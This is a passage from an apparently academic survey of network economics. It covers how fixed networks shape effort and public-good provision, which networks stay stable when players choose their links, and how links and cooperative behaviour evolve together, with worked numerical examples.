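These results assume that nobody forms a new link after the removal. In the line, if Ann and Cara link to each other after the planner removes Ben, total effort is 2.67, the same as if the planner had removed Ann. Ben is then no longer a better target than anyone else.

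Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Who is the Key Player?*, tested how much it matters to assume that friendships stay fixed when a student is removed. They used data on 173 students at an American school, who had named their friends and reported how often they smoked, drank, skipped school and the like. They estimated how much friends influenced one another's delinquency and, separately, how students chose friends. They then simulated removing each student and allowed the others to change their friendships. Removing the key player cut total delinquency by 7.4%, compared with 1.5% for the most delinquent student and 1.3% for a random one. The ranking of students to remove was nearly the same as when friendships stayed fixed, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

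This is decent evidence that the assumption is harmless for ranking targets in a network of school friends, but much weaker evidence about criminals. In the friendship model, students prefer friends who are similar to them, who name them back or who share their friends, but how much a friend currently offends doesn't affect the choice. A drug dealer who loses a supplier will look for another, and the simulation leaves out that kind of relinking.

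### When a neighbour's effort replaces one's own

*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies the opposite case, in which a neighbour's effort is a perfect substitute for one's own. Players provide a *local public good*, such as the results of a seed trial, which benefits the provider and all the provider's neighbours. Each player wants a certain amount of it, which can be set at 1. If a player's neighbours provide less than 1 in total, the player makes up the difference, and otherwise does nothing.

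Every such network has an equilibrium in which some players, the specialists, provide 1 and everyone else free-rides. *Heterogeneity and Networks* (Goyal, 2018) describes how to find one by going through the players in any order and making each a specialist unless they are linked to one already chosen. No two specialists are then linked, so each has to provide the full amount, and everyone else is linked to at least one specialist.

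The result depends on the order in which the players adjust their efforts. In the line, either Ben provides 1 and the others nothing, or Ann and Cara provide 1 each and Ben nothing. The first outcome takes less total effort, but a small disturbance moves the players away from it. If Ben cuts his effort slightly, Ann and Cara each make up the shortfall, so he receives twice as much as he cut and cuts further. In the triangle, any three efforts that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, so one player may provide everything even though all three have the same position.

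New links can also do harm here, whereas in the linear-quadratic game they always raise total effort. Jackson and Zenou describe a version in which the good is a book that its owner lends to neighbours. Six people form two separate lines of three, and the middle person in each line buys a copy. If the two middle people become friends, one of them can borrow from the other and stops buying. The two people who used to borrow from the one who stopped must then each buy a copy. The group now buys three copies instead of two, even though everyone already had access to a book.

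An equilibrium with specialists is guaranteed to exist only if benefits flow both ways along each link. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines one-way links, such as those between an upstream town that cleans a river and the towns below it. Suppose Ben benefits from Ann's effort, Cara from Ben's and Ann from Cara's. If Ann provides 1, Ben does nothing, so Cara must provide 1, and then Ann has no reason to provide anything. In the only equilibrium, each provides one half. Huang and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium is never stable unless everyone is either a specialist or a free rider, so this circle of three has no stable equilibrium.

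A network can lack an equilibrium with specialists only if it contains a circle with an odd number of players. In random networks, the chance that such an equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the number of players grows. But unless P equals NP, there is no efficient general method for deciding whether a particular network has one.

### Partial substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

A neighbour's effort often replaces only part of a player's own. For example, a seed trial on the next farm may be less informative than one on the farmer's own soil. If each unit of a neighbour's effort reduces a player's best response by δ, where δ is between 0 and 1, the best response is 1 − δ Σ sⱼ, or zero if that is negative. This is the earlier rule with the sign reversed, and the reversal changes who works hardest.

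The table gives equilibrium efforts for five players in a line, an example from Bramoullé and Kranton, with an effect of 0.3 in each direction.

| | End | Second | Middle | Fourth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1.66 | 2.19 | 2.32 | 2.19 | 1.66 |
| Substitutes | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

When players are arranged in a line and their efforts are complements, effort rises steadily towards the middle. When efforts are substitutes, the end players work hardest because they have only one neighbour to rely on. Their neighbours can then do little, so the middle player has to do more. Predicting effort from position therefore requires knowing whether efforts are complements or substitutes.

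*Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) shows that such a game has exactly one equilibrium if δ times the absolute value of G's lowest eigenvalue, which is negative, is below 1. This absolute value measures how strongly a change rebounds, as one player does more, the neighbours do less, their neighbours do more, and so on.

Rebounds are strongest when the players form two sides, with links between the sides and none within them. For example, consider two networks of six players, each with three neighbours. In the first, the players form two sides of three, and each player is linked to everyone on the other side. In the second, the players form two triangles, and each player is also linked to one player in the other triangle. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 in the first network and −2 in the second. Both networks have an equilibrium in which everyone makes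 the same effort, which is 0.45 at δ = 0.4.

In the network of triangles, this is the only equilibrium. In the two-sided network it is unstable. If everyone on one side works slightly harder, each player on the other side cuts back by 1.2 times that amount, and the first side's increase then grows to 1.44 times its original size. This continues until each player on one side provides 1 and the other side provides nothing. In the triangles, some of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so when one cuts back the other has a reason not to, and the disturbance dies out. The outcomes differ even though the two networks have the same number of players, links and neighbours per player.

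Bramoullé and colleagues prove that once δ times the absolute value of the network's lowest eigenvalue exceeds 1, every stable equilibrium leaves at least one player idle. This limits both earlier results. With substitutes, efforts follow a centrality formula only when δ is small enough for everyone to stay active. Equilibria that divide players strictly into specialists and free riders can exist when δ is below 1, as in the two-sided network, but they are guaranteed to exist in every network only when δ = 1. For example, four players in a line have no such equilibrium at δ = 0.8. They have a stable equilibrium in which one end player provides 1, the next provides nothing, and the other two provide 0.56 each.

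Even this result depends on best responses that are linear in the neighbours' efforts. For substitutes in general, an equilibrium might not exist, and if it does, it might not be unique, according to *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026).

### What position explains

The case for fixed-network models is strongest when feedback is weak enough that there is only one equilibrium. A researcher who knows the links and the size of α or δ can then calculate what every player will do, and it can be obvious when the prediction is wrong. Few other models of social influence make such specific predictions. For instance, if friends' study efforts are complements, a student who has all of another student's friends and more should work at least as hard as that student, other things being equal.

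Where there are several equilibria, the models predict much less. Bramoullé and Kranton write that little is known about how a player's position relates to effort when some players make no effort or the maximum effort. Even where the equilibrium is unique, the predicted effort levels may be wrong. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose their own links and then made more effort than the equilibrium level for the network they had built.

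The larger gap is that Ballester and colleagues do not explain the links themselves. They acknowledge that their analysis takes the network as fixed, and suggest a first stage in which each player decides whether to stay in the network or leave. That stage would explain who belongs to the network but not who is linked to whom.

Yet players in the model have strong reasons to care about their links. In the basic linear-quadratic game, a player's equilibrium payoff is half the square of their effort, and therefore of their centrality. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (2026) uses this result to motivate a model in which players choose links to become central. Ann and Cara get about 1.02 each in the line and would get 2 each in the triangle. They would both want the link between them unless it cost each of them more than about 0.98, and the fixed-network model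 doesn't explain why they don't have it.

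## Which networks are stable when players choose their links

Economists who study network formation ask whether two people would both want a link given its price, and how the link would affect everyone else.

Models of network formation treat links as choices because people usually have some say over whom they deal with. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, uses jobs as an example. In one Massachusetts town, more than half of the residents surveyed had found their jobs through personal contacts. Contacts affect who gets work, and the prospect of work affects which contacts people keep up. A model with fixed contacts captures only the first effect, so it may mislead anyone planning a policy that changes the value of contacts. It also cannot show whether people build the network that would serve them best, and they often do not.

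### When both players must agree

Write uᵢ(g) for player i's payoff in network g, and g + ij or g − ij for the same network with the link between i and j added or removed. Jackson and Wolinsky call g pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

1. For every link ij in g, uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij).
2. For every unlinked pair ij, if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g).

This is a weak test, since it considers one link at a time and at most two people. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, defends it as a minimum requirement. If a procedure for making links stops only when nobody wants a further change, the network it stops at must be pairwise stable.

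Jackson and Wolinsky apply the test to the *connections model*, in which friends pass on information and favours. A friend is worth δ, a friend of a friend δ², someone three links away δ³, and so on, with δ below 1. Each player also loses c for each of their own links.

In an example with four people, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. A friend is then worth 0.5, a friend of a friend 0.25 and someone three links away 0.125.

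| Network | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Star | −0.3 for the centre, 0.4 for each of the others | 0.9 |
| Line | 0.275 for each end, 0.05 for each middle player | 0.65 |
| Circle | 0.05 each | 0.2 |
| Empty | 0 each | 0 |
| Complete | −0.3 each | −1.2 |

The star has the highest total payoff, but each link costs the centre 0.6 and brings it only 0.5, so the centre cuts links. For the same reason, no one keeps a link to a person who has no other links, so in a stable network everyone with any links has at least two. Among four people, this leaves the triangle, the circle and a few denser networks. In each of these, someone can cut a link and still reach the same person indirectly, which saves 0.6 and loses at most 0.375. Only the empty network is pairwise stable.

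Jackson points out that all four people would be better off in a line than in this outcome, so the problem isn't just that a better network would benefit the wrong people.

The conflict depends on the cost of a link. For four people and δ = 0.5, the results are:

| Cost of a link | Highest total payoff | Pairwise stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete network | Complete network only |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, and also the circle (below 0.375) or the line (above it) |
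| 0.5 to 0.75 | Star | Empty network only |
| Above 0.75 | Empty network | Empty network only |

Players can also end up with too many links. With five players and a cost of 0.55, a circle is stable, because each neighbour brings enough indirect contacts to be worth keeping. The circle has five links and a total payoff of 2, while a star would have four links and a total payoff of 2.6.

Overlinking is worse in Jackson and Wolinsky's model of co-authors, who split their time equally among their projects. Player i's payoff from a project with j is 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of projects each has. Suppose Ann works only with Ben, and Cara only with Dan. Each gets 3. If Ann and Cara start a project together, their payoffs rise to 3.25 each, while Ben and Dan, who now have half of their partners' time, get only 2 each. Ben and Dan then have reasons to find new partners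 too. The only stable network among four authors is the complete one, where each gets about 2.33.

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no single rule for dividing the proceeds always makes the highest-earning network stable, if the rule treats players alike and keeps each connected group's earnings within the group. Suppose that a linked pair earns 1, three people in a line earn 1.1 and a triangle earns 1. The line earns the most, but its middle player could get 0.5 by cutting one link, so the rule must give that player at least 0.5 to keep the line stable. This leaves at most 0.3 for each end player. Each would get a third in a triangle, so the end players link to each other and the group's earnings fall to 1.

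Dividing the total value equally across the whole society would remove the conflict, but it would take value from groups that could do better by leaving. Jackson shows that the difficulty comes from players with a single link. If a network's value depends only on its shape, and some network with the highest total value gives every linked player at least two links, then a suitable rule for dividing the value can make a highest-value network stable.

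### When one player can make a link alone

Some links do not need consent, as when an author cites a paper or one website links to another. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) study such links, assuming that the player who starts a link bears its whole cost. Each player's choice takes effect whatever the others do, so Nash equilibrium works again as a test of stability.

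This can make the star an equilibrium. Suppose in the four-person example that the player who starts a link pays 0.6 and the other pays nothing, while both get the benefits. If the three outer players each start a link to the centre, they get 0.4 each and the centre gets 1.5. The star is now stable because the centre has no costs to save. It also helps that a link costs 0.6 in total, down from 1.2. The empty network is an equilibrium too, because the first link still costs the player who starts it more than it brings them.

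Bala and Goyal also let players revise their links over time. Under various conditions, play quickly reaches an equilibrium network with a simple shape, such as a star or a wheel. In a wheel, each player forms one link and information travels around the ring. In many cases the equilibrium network is also socially efficient. These results are much more favorable than those for links that require both players' consent, but they apply to fewer relationships.

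### Improving paths and cycles

Pairwise stability identifies networks at which players might stop changing links, but not whether they would reach one. *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Watts, 2002) studies this process using *improving paths*, which are sequences of networks in which each step adds or cuts one link. If a step cuts a link, at least one of its two players must gain. If it adds one, neither player may lose and at least one must gain. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads out of it.

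There are only finitely many networks for a given group, so players who keep making improvements must either reach a stable network or enter a cycle. Jackson and Watts give an example of a cycle among traders. Each trader receives one unit of one of two goods, chosen by coin toss, and needs both to be satisfied. Traders can trade with anyone they can reach through links. In suitable units, access to one other trader is worth 12, access to two is worth 16, and access to three is worth 18, while each link costs each of its two players 5.

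| Links | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann–Ben, Cara–Dan | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Ben and Cara link |
| Ann–Ben–Cara–Dan | 13 | 8 | 8 | 13 | Cara drops Dan |
| Ann–Ben–Cara | 11 | 6 | 11 | 0 | Ben drops Cara |
| Ann–Ben | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Cara and Dan link |

The last step restores the first network. Cara drops her link to Dan because it adds only 2 to the value of her trade and costs her 5, though Dan also benefits Ann and Ben.

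No other network is stable either. Any link that closes a loop is not worth its cost here, so a stable network has no loops. A connected group of three or more without loops includes a trader with only one link, whose partner saves 5 and loses at most 4 by cutting it. A stable network could therefore contain only separate pairs and isolated traders, but two isolated traders would link, and so would members of two different pairs.

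Jackson reports in his survey that, when players are never indifferent about a link, payoffs rule out cycles if and only if one can assign a number to every network so that each improving step leads to a network with a higher number. The *Myerson value*, a rule for dividing proceeds, always meets this condition. It pays players their average contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble.

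### Choosing links and effort together

So far, each network has come with ready-made payoffs. In *Games on Endogenous Networks*, Sadler and Golub let players choose actions as well, and treat a network together with everyone's actions as one outcome. An outcome is *strictly pairwise stable* if it meets three conditions:

1. Each player's action is a best response to the others on that network.
2. Every player would be worse off after dropping any one of their links.
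3. For any two unlinked players, at least one would be worse off if they linked.

An outcome is *strictly pairwise Nash stable* if, in addition, nobody can gain by changing their action and dropping any number of their links at the same time. "Strictly" means that equal payoffs count against stability.

Both older approaches are special cases. A modeller can represent a fixed network by adding a large bonus to the payoffs for each link in it and a large penalty for every other link. Nobody then wants to change a link, and the stable outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the original game. This doesn't explain why the network has those links, because the modeller has assumed that the players prefer them. To represent pure network formation, the modeller gives each player only one possible action.

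The effort game from the previous section, with three players and α = 0.25, shows how the two concepts differ. Suppose each link costs each of its two players 0.55. Players take current efforts as given when they consider a link, so each of the two values it at α times the product of their efforts.

| Network | Efforts | Payoffs after link costs | Value of an existing link | Value of a missing link |
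|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 each | 0.5 each | – | 0.25 |
| One pair | 1.33 each for the pair, 1 for the third player | 0.34 each for the pair, 0.5 for the third player | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Line | 1.71 for Ben, 1.43 for Ann and Cara | 0.37 for Ben, 0.47 for Ann and Cara | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Triangle | 2 each | 0.9 each | 1 | – |

In a pairwise stable outcome, every existing link is worth more than 0.55 and every missing link would be worth less. The empty network, the line and the triangle are stable, but the single pair is not. Each of these networks has exactly one equilibrium in efforts, but when players also choose their links, the same payoffs allow three stable outcomes.

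The line passes only because players consider one change at a time. If Ann drops her link to Ben and keeps her effort at 1.43, her payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.41. But if she also cuts her effort to 1, she gets 0.5. Ben gains even more by dropping both his links and cutting his effort to 1. The line is therefore not pairwise Nash stable. The triangle is pairwise Nash stable, because a player who drops one link and adjusts her effort gets only 0.58, and one who drops both gets 0.5. The empty network also remains stable, since it has no links to drop.

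### Why only two shapes are possible

Ten players can form about 12 million differently shaped networks, so listing and checking them is not a practical way to find the stable ones. Sadler and Golub narrow the field with assumptions about the order of players' preferences. In the simplest version, a link's value depends only on the actions of the two people it joins:

uᵢ = vᵢ(s) + Σ g(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where s is the list of everyone's actions, the sum runs over i's neighbours and vᵢ can be any function. In the effort game, g is αsᵢsⱼ − 0.55.

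Two assumptions about g together determine the shape of every strictly pairwise stable network. A game has *positive spillovers* if players who do more are more attractive partners, and *negative spillovers* if they are less attractive. It has *action–link complements* if players who do more also want more links, and *action–link substitutes* if they want fewer.

| | Positive spillovers | Negative spillovers |
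|---|---|---|
| **Action–link complements** | Nested split graph; the best connected do most | Ordered overlapping cliques |
| **Action–link substitutes** | Ordered overlapping cliques | Nested split graph; the best connected do least |

In a *nested split graph*, a player with more neighbours than another is linked to all of the other's neighbours. A star is an example. Some economists think lending networks among banks are roughly nested split graphs. A *clique* is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else. In a network of *ordered overlapping cliques*, one can rank the players so that each is linked to everyone close enough in rank.

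Nested split graphs arise when the most attractive players are also the keenest to link. Suppose that Ann works harder than Cara in the effort game, which makes her both more attractive and keener to link. If Dan and Cara are linked, they both want that link. Dan therefore also wants a link with Ann, and Ann wants one with Dan, so they must be linked. By the same argument, Ann must be linked to everyone else who is linked to Cara.

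Cliques arise when the most attractive players are the choosiest. Students who study hard may have little time for friends but be good company for others who want to learn. Suppose that Ann studies most, Ben less and Cara least, and that Ann and Cara are friends. Since Ann accepts Cara, she also accepts Ben, who studies more. Ben is less choosy than Ann, so he accepts Cara, and therefore Ann too. Cara is less choosy than Ann, who accepts Ben, so Cara accepts him too. All three are therefore friends with one another and form a clique.

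The prediction rules out no network of three players, because every such network is a nested split graph. With four players, it rules out the line, the circle and two separate pairs. With ten, only 512 of the roughly 12 million possible shapes are nested split graphs.

When players choose their links, the shape of a stable network depends on which players want links and which players others want to link to, not on whether efforts are strategic complements or substitutes. Two games with opposite best responses can therefore produce the same kind of network. On a fixed network, the distinction between complements and substitutes determined whether players in the middle of a line or at its ends exerted the most effort.

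Competition for status can split a group into separate cliques. People who spend conspicuously gain more from having friends to impress, but they make their friends feel poor. In Sadler and Golub's example, each friend is worth 1, and a player loses δ for each unit by which a friend outspends them. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the connections model.) Suppose the members of each clique spend as much as they can sustain. In a clique of k people, that is b + (k − 1)δ each, where b is what a person would spend alone. Members of larger cliques therefore spend more, and people in a small clique refuse to befriend them if the gap is too wide. A group of ten stays in one clique if δ is below about 0.35, but can split into cliques of one, two, three and four if δ exceeds 1.

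### Several stable networks, or none

The theorem about shapes holds for every stable outcome, so a researcher can use it without knowing which outcome will occur. Sadler and Golub also note that allowing players more ways to deviate can only remove outcomes from the list of stable ones. But the theorem does not determine whether three people will end up in the triangle or with no links at all, which a policymaker would want to know.

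Jackson and Watts use stochastic stability to choose among stable networks. In their process, links sometimes form or break by mistake, against the players' wishes. Suppose that efforts in the three-player game settle after each change of links. Getting from the empty network to the triangle then takes three mistaken links, because the players would not add any of them deliberately. Getting back takes only two mistaken cuts, because the two players who are still linked then cut their link deliberately. The empty network is therefore the only stochastically stable one, although each player's payoff is 0.5 there and 0.9 in the triangle.

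Finding the stochastically stable networks can be laborious in larger groups. In *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks*, Tercieux and Vannetelbosch (2004) simplify the task with a stricter form of pairwise stability that at most one network can satisfy. If a network satisfies it, that network is the only stochastically stable one.

Sadler and Golub suggest that when players start as strangers, we keep only the outcomes they can reach from the empty network by adding one worthwhile link at a time. This rule also selects the empty network in the three-player game, because the first link is worth 0.25 and costs 0.55.

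People in a laboratory experiment did better than these rules suggest. In *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh had groups of six form links by mutual consent. When several networks were pairwise stable, participants tended to coordinate on one with high payoffs. Six people who can keep trying may escape a bad network more easily than the theory implies, so its predictions of bad outcomes probably fit large or poorly informed groups better.

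In the same experiment, play tended to converge when a pairwise stable network existed and did not converge when none did. If a model has no stable network, that may therefore be a correct prediction that links will keep changing. Sadler and Golub give conditions that guarantee a stable outcome. The effort game always has a stable outcome at α = 0.25 with three players, because a link is worth the same to both of its players. This means a single quantity rises whenever a player improves their effort or a pair improves their link, and the outcome where that quantity is highest is stable.

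### How far ahead players look

In the line, Ann and Cara reject a link that would raise both their payoffs from 0.47 to 0.9. They value the link at 0.51 based on current efforts, ignoring the extra work that all three would do once it formed. Players who foresaw that extra work would make the link, so the line would not be stable.

Players would not leave the empty network even if they foresaw how linking would change their efforts. Two players who link get only 0.34 each, even after raising their efforts, so all three would have to link at once. *Strong stability*, a more demanding test that Jackson describes in his survey, allows any group to rearrange its links together. Only the triangle passes it here, but in many games no network does.

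It is reasonable to assume that players are short-sighted in large networks, where nobody can work out how others will react. Jackson doubts that the assumption suits airlines choosing alliances, for example, since they are few and watch one another closely, but the laboratory evidence mostly supports it. Pantz and Ziegelmeyer, whom Jackson cites, found little forward-looking behaviour even in settings designed to encourage it. In Carrillo and Gaduh's experiment, most individual choices made sense for a player who looked only one step ahead.

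### How general the results are

Sadler and Golub acknowledge that real networks are messier than nested split graphs or ordered cliques. If the prediction is read strictly, one friendship in the wrong place refutes it. To allow for more complicated networks, they discuss relaxing the assumptions that links treat all players alike and that a link's value depends only on the two people it joins. They also recommend the basic model for fairly small communities, where a person could realistically keep up links with most of the others. Part of their motivation was that a scheme to regroup cadets at the US Air Force Academy had failed after the cadets chose their own friends.

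A small change to the payoffs can eliminate the cliques. Bolletta (2021) studied students who care about the average effort of their friends, whereas Sadler and Golub's players care about the sum. He claimed that if two students are friends, everyone whose natural inclination to work lies between theirs belongs to a clique with them. Golub, Hsieh and Sadler (2023) refuted this with a three-player counterexample in *On the Difficulty of Characterizing Network Formation with Endogenous Behavior*.

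Bolletta's payoffs easily give another example. Suppose that Ann would make an effort of 10 if she studied alone, Ben 8 and Cara 4. A student with friends makes an effort equal to 80% of the effort they would make alone plus 20% of their friends' average effort. Each friendship is also worth 3.4 in itself, and students foresee how efforts will change. If Ann is friends with both Ben and Cara, who are not friends with each other, she makes an effort of about 9.3, Ben 8.3 and Cara 5.1.

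Ann keeps Cara as a friend, although Cara lowers the average effort of Ann's friends from 8.3 to 6.7. The lower average reduces Ann's payoff by about 3.2, which is less than the friendship adds. Ben's only friend is Ann, so befriending Cara would lower his friends' average effort by more, from 9.3 to 7.1. That would reduce his payoff by about 3.6, which is more than the friendship would add, so he refuses. Nobody wants to drop a friend either, so the network is pairwise Nash stable, even though Ben ranks between Ann and Cara, who are friends, and is linked only to Ann.

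The argument for cliques fails because Ben is no longer less choosy than Ann. How much worse off a new friend makes him depends on the friends he already has, so a ranking of players by effort or ability doesn't determine who will accept whom. Golub and colleagues conclude that clean descriptions of stable outcomes are "difficult to obtain" when players choose both links and effort. They refuted one theorem but did not prove that general results are impossible, and Sadler and Golub's own theorem is unaffected. Whether that theorem applies to a particular school depends on whether students respond to the total or the average effort of their friends, which is hard to tell from who is friends with whom.

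## How behaviour and links evolve together

In models of network formation, players weigh the value of each link against its cost. Evolutionary models assume simpler reasoning. Players repeat what has worked for them or copy others who are doing well, and their links and behaviour change together. The outcome often depends on which changes faster.

Skyrms and Pemantle distinguish changes in who meets whom (*structure dynamics*) from changes in what people do (*strategic dynamics*). They modelled both in 2000, when almost nobody else had. In their example, a bullied child can either run away (structure) or learn to fight better (strategy).

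### Learning whom to visit

In one model, every agent keeps a weight for each of the others, and all the weights start at 1. Each morning the agent picks someone to visit, with probability proportional to these weights, and then adds the payoff from the visit to that person's weight.

Suppose that every visit gives the visitor a payoff of 1. Preferences still form, even though nobody has a reason to prefer anyone. If Ann can visit Ben or Cara, she is equally likely to choose either on the first day. If she happens to visit Ben, his weight rises from 1 to 2, so her chance of returning to him is two thirds. After a second visit to him, it is three quarters. Each further visit changes the proportions less, so her habits settle down, but the long-run share of her visits that goes to Ben is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In a simulated run with ten agents, habits seemed to settle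 after a few hundred rounds, and one agent was visiting another more than half the time. No quality of the favoured agent explains this, though someone who recorded the network might look for one.

If visits are unpleasant instead, each visit makes an agent less likely to return to the same person, and agents end up visiting everyone equally often. Skyrms and Pemantle conclude that the usual assumption that agents meet at random suits enemies better than friends.

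Suppose that agents gradually forget past payoffs, multiplying all their old weights by 0.9 before adding the latest payoff, and that hosts enjoy visits as much as visitors do. After thirty rounds without a meeting, the weight an agent gives to another falls to about 4% of its former value. The group breaks up, mostly into pairs who visit only each other. Stars can also form, in which several agents visit only a central one, who divides their own visits among them. If agents occasionally visit someone at random, the larger stars dissolve, because two outer members who happen to meet can become a pair. The stochastically stable states consist of pairs, plus one group of three if the number of agents is odd.

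These results describe the long run, which the process may never reach. In a later paper, *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms simulated six agents who meet in threes and find every meeting equally rewarding. They ran 1,000 simulations at each rate of forgetting, for up to a million rounds.

| Share of old weights forgotten each round | Simulations that split into two separate groups of three |
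|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 40% | 994 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 20% | 0 |

They also prove that the split eventually happens whatever the rate of forgetting. But the waiting time grows exponentially as forgetting weakens, so at a rate of 20% an observer is unlikely to see the split.

### Stag hunters who find each other

If the visitors play the stag hunt with the same payoffs as before, a stag hunter gains nothing by visiting a rabbit hunter, so the weight on that visit never grows. Each visit to another stag hunter adds 1 to the weight on visiting that player. If nobody changes what they hunt and nobody forgets, everyone ends up visiting only players who hunt the same thing.

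This sorting changes which animal is better to hunt. When half of the hunters hunt stag and everyone meets at random, hunting rabbit has the higher payoff. Once the stag hunters have found each other, they get 1 and rabbit hunters get 0.75. Hunters will therefore choose rabbit if they compare the payoffs early and stag if they compare them later.

Skyrms and Pemantle tested this in 1,000-round simulations in which hunters occasionally switched to whichever type had done better in the previous round.

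| Chance of switching | Initial weights | Simulations in which everyone ended up hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 or 0.01 | 1,000 | Under 1% |

In the first two rows, all the remaining simulations ended with everyone hunting rabbit. In the third row, links change more slowly, instead of behaviour changing faster. A first successful visit raises a weight only from 1,000 to 1,001, so hunters are still meeting almost at random when they decide what to hunt.

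The same game with the same payoffs can therefore end well most of the time or badly almost every time, depending on the time-scale ratio. Even with slow switching, 29% of the simulations in the second row ended with everyone hunting rabbit.

### When links change much faster than behaviour

If links change fast enough, we can calculate how behaviour evolves without tracking who is linked to whom. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak showed this in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), using a model called *active linking*, in which links form and break at rates that depend on how the two players behave. For example, if a link takes an average of one week to form and then lasts an average of four weeks, it exists 80% of the time.

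If links come and go many times before anyone changes their behaviour, each kind of link contributes to a player's total payoff in proportion to the share of time it exists. One can therefore multiply each payoff by that share. The players behave as if they were in a well-mixed population playing the game with these adjusted payoffs.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators are linked 80% of the time, a cooperator and a defector 40%, and two defectors 20%.

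| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 |
| Defect | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |

In the original game, defecting always gives a higher payoff. In the new one, cooperating is better against cooperators and defecting is better against defectors, so the dilemma has become a coordination game like the stag hunt. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 2.4x and a defector gets 1.6x + 0.2(1 − x). These payoffs are equal when x is 0.2. Above that threshold, cooperators do better and take over, and below it they die out.

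Fast linking protects cooperation that is already fairly common, but it doesn't explain how cooperation becomes common. By contrast, on a fixed network where b/c exceeds k, selection favours even a single cooperator.

For the donation game, let r be the proportion by which links between a cooperator and a defector are rarer than links between two cooperators. In the example, r is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5. Pacheco and colleagues show that the dilemma becomes a coordination game if r > c/b, and that cooperators then need a starting share of about

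(1 − r)c / [r(b − c)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 50%. These payoffs are the ones from the example with 1 subtracted from each. The subtraction would make no difference in an ordinary well-mixed population, but here it raises the threshold from 20% to 50%, because cooperators have more links and so lose more. Modellers therefore have to decide how much a link is worth compared with having no link, a question they can often ignore when the network is fixed.

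The outcome also depends on whether players compare total or average payoffs. With these link shares, cooperators have twice as many links as defectors, but both have the same mix of neighbours. If half of the population cooperates, two thirds of everyone's neighbours are cooperators. The average payoff per link is then 2 for a cooperator and 3 for a defector, so cooperation fails if players compare averages.

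Cooperation can survive when payoffs are averaged over links if cooperators have a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors do. Suppose that links between two cooperators or two defectors exist 80% of the time, and mixed links only 20%. When half the players cooperate, 80% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 20% of a defector's, and the average payoffs are 2.4 for cooperators and 1.6 for defectors. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that active linking helped cooperation fairly robustly, including when they normalised each player's payoff.

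When players form links easily, they have to drop links with defectors much more than twice as fast as links between cooperators for cooperation to survive at modest benefits. Pacheco and colleagues consider links that last in proportion to what the two players earn from them on average. In the donation game, a mixed link, between a cooperator and a defector, then lasts half as long as a link between two cooperators. If links between cooperators exist 80% of the time, mixed links still exist 67% of the time, and cooperation survives only if b/c exceeds 6.

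Fast linking can also help cooperation in the snowdrift game, where placing players on a grid often reduced it. If r exceeds c/(2b), shovelling becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, and it can spread from a single player to the whole population.

### Degrees of cooperation

In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), players can cooperate at any level from 0 to 1, and they gradually imitate others, especially those with higher payoffs. The strength of a link quickly settles at the average of the two players' levels, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, 0.5 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors.

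Suppose that some players start as full cooperators and the rest as full defectors. The formula for active linking then gives a minimum starting share of cooperators of c/(b − c), or 25% if b is 5 and c is 1. Russell and colleagues arrive at the same minimum. They prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the initial share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). If the share is strictly inside this range and players respond very strongly to payoffs, everyone ends up close to full cooperation.

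The second condition, b > 3c, is stricter than the formula for all-or-nothing cooperation, which requires b > 2c. It comes from the case where all players cooperate at nearly the same level. A player who cooperates slightly more than the others then gets stronger links, which bring more benefit. But cooperating more raises that player's cost on each link, and the stronger links raise it further. The added benefit exceeds both added costs only if b > 3c.

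Without random variation, players only move towards cooperation levels that someone already has, and all end up at the same level. Russell and colleagues then added small random changes in behaviour. In a simulation with b = 4 and c = 1, players with responsive links drifted towards more cooperation, while players on a complete fixed network drifted towards defection.

### Dropping defectors one link at a time

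In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts follow individual links, so they can study speeds between the two extremes. Their simulations have 1,000 players with an average of 30 links each, and half of the players cooperate at the start. At each step, one of two things happens:

1. With probability 1/(1 + W), a random player compares total payoffs with a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's behaviour. The higher the neighbour's payoff is by comparison, the likelier this is.
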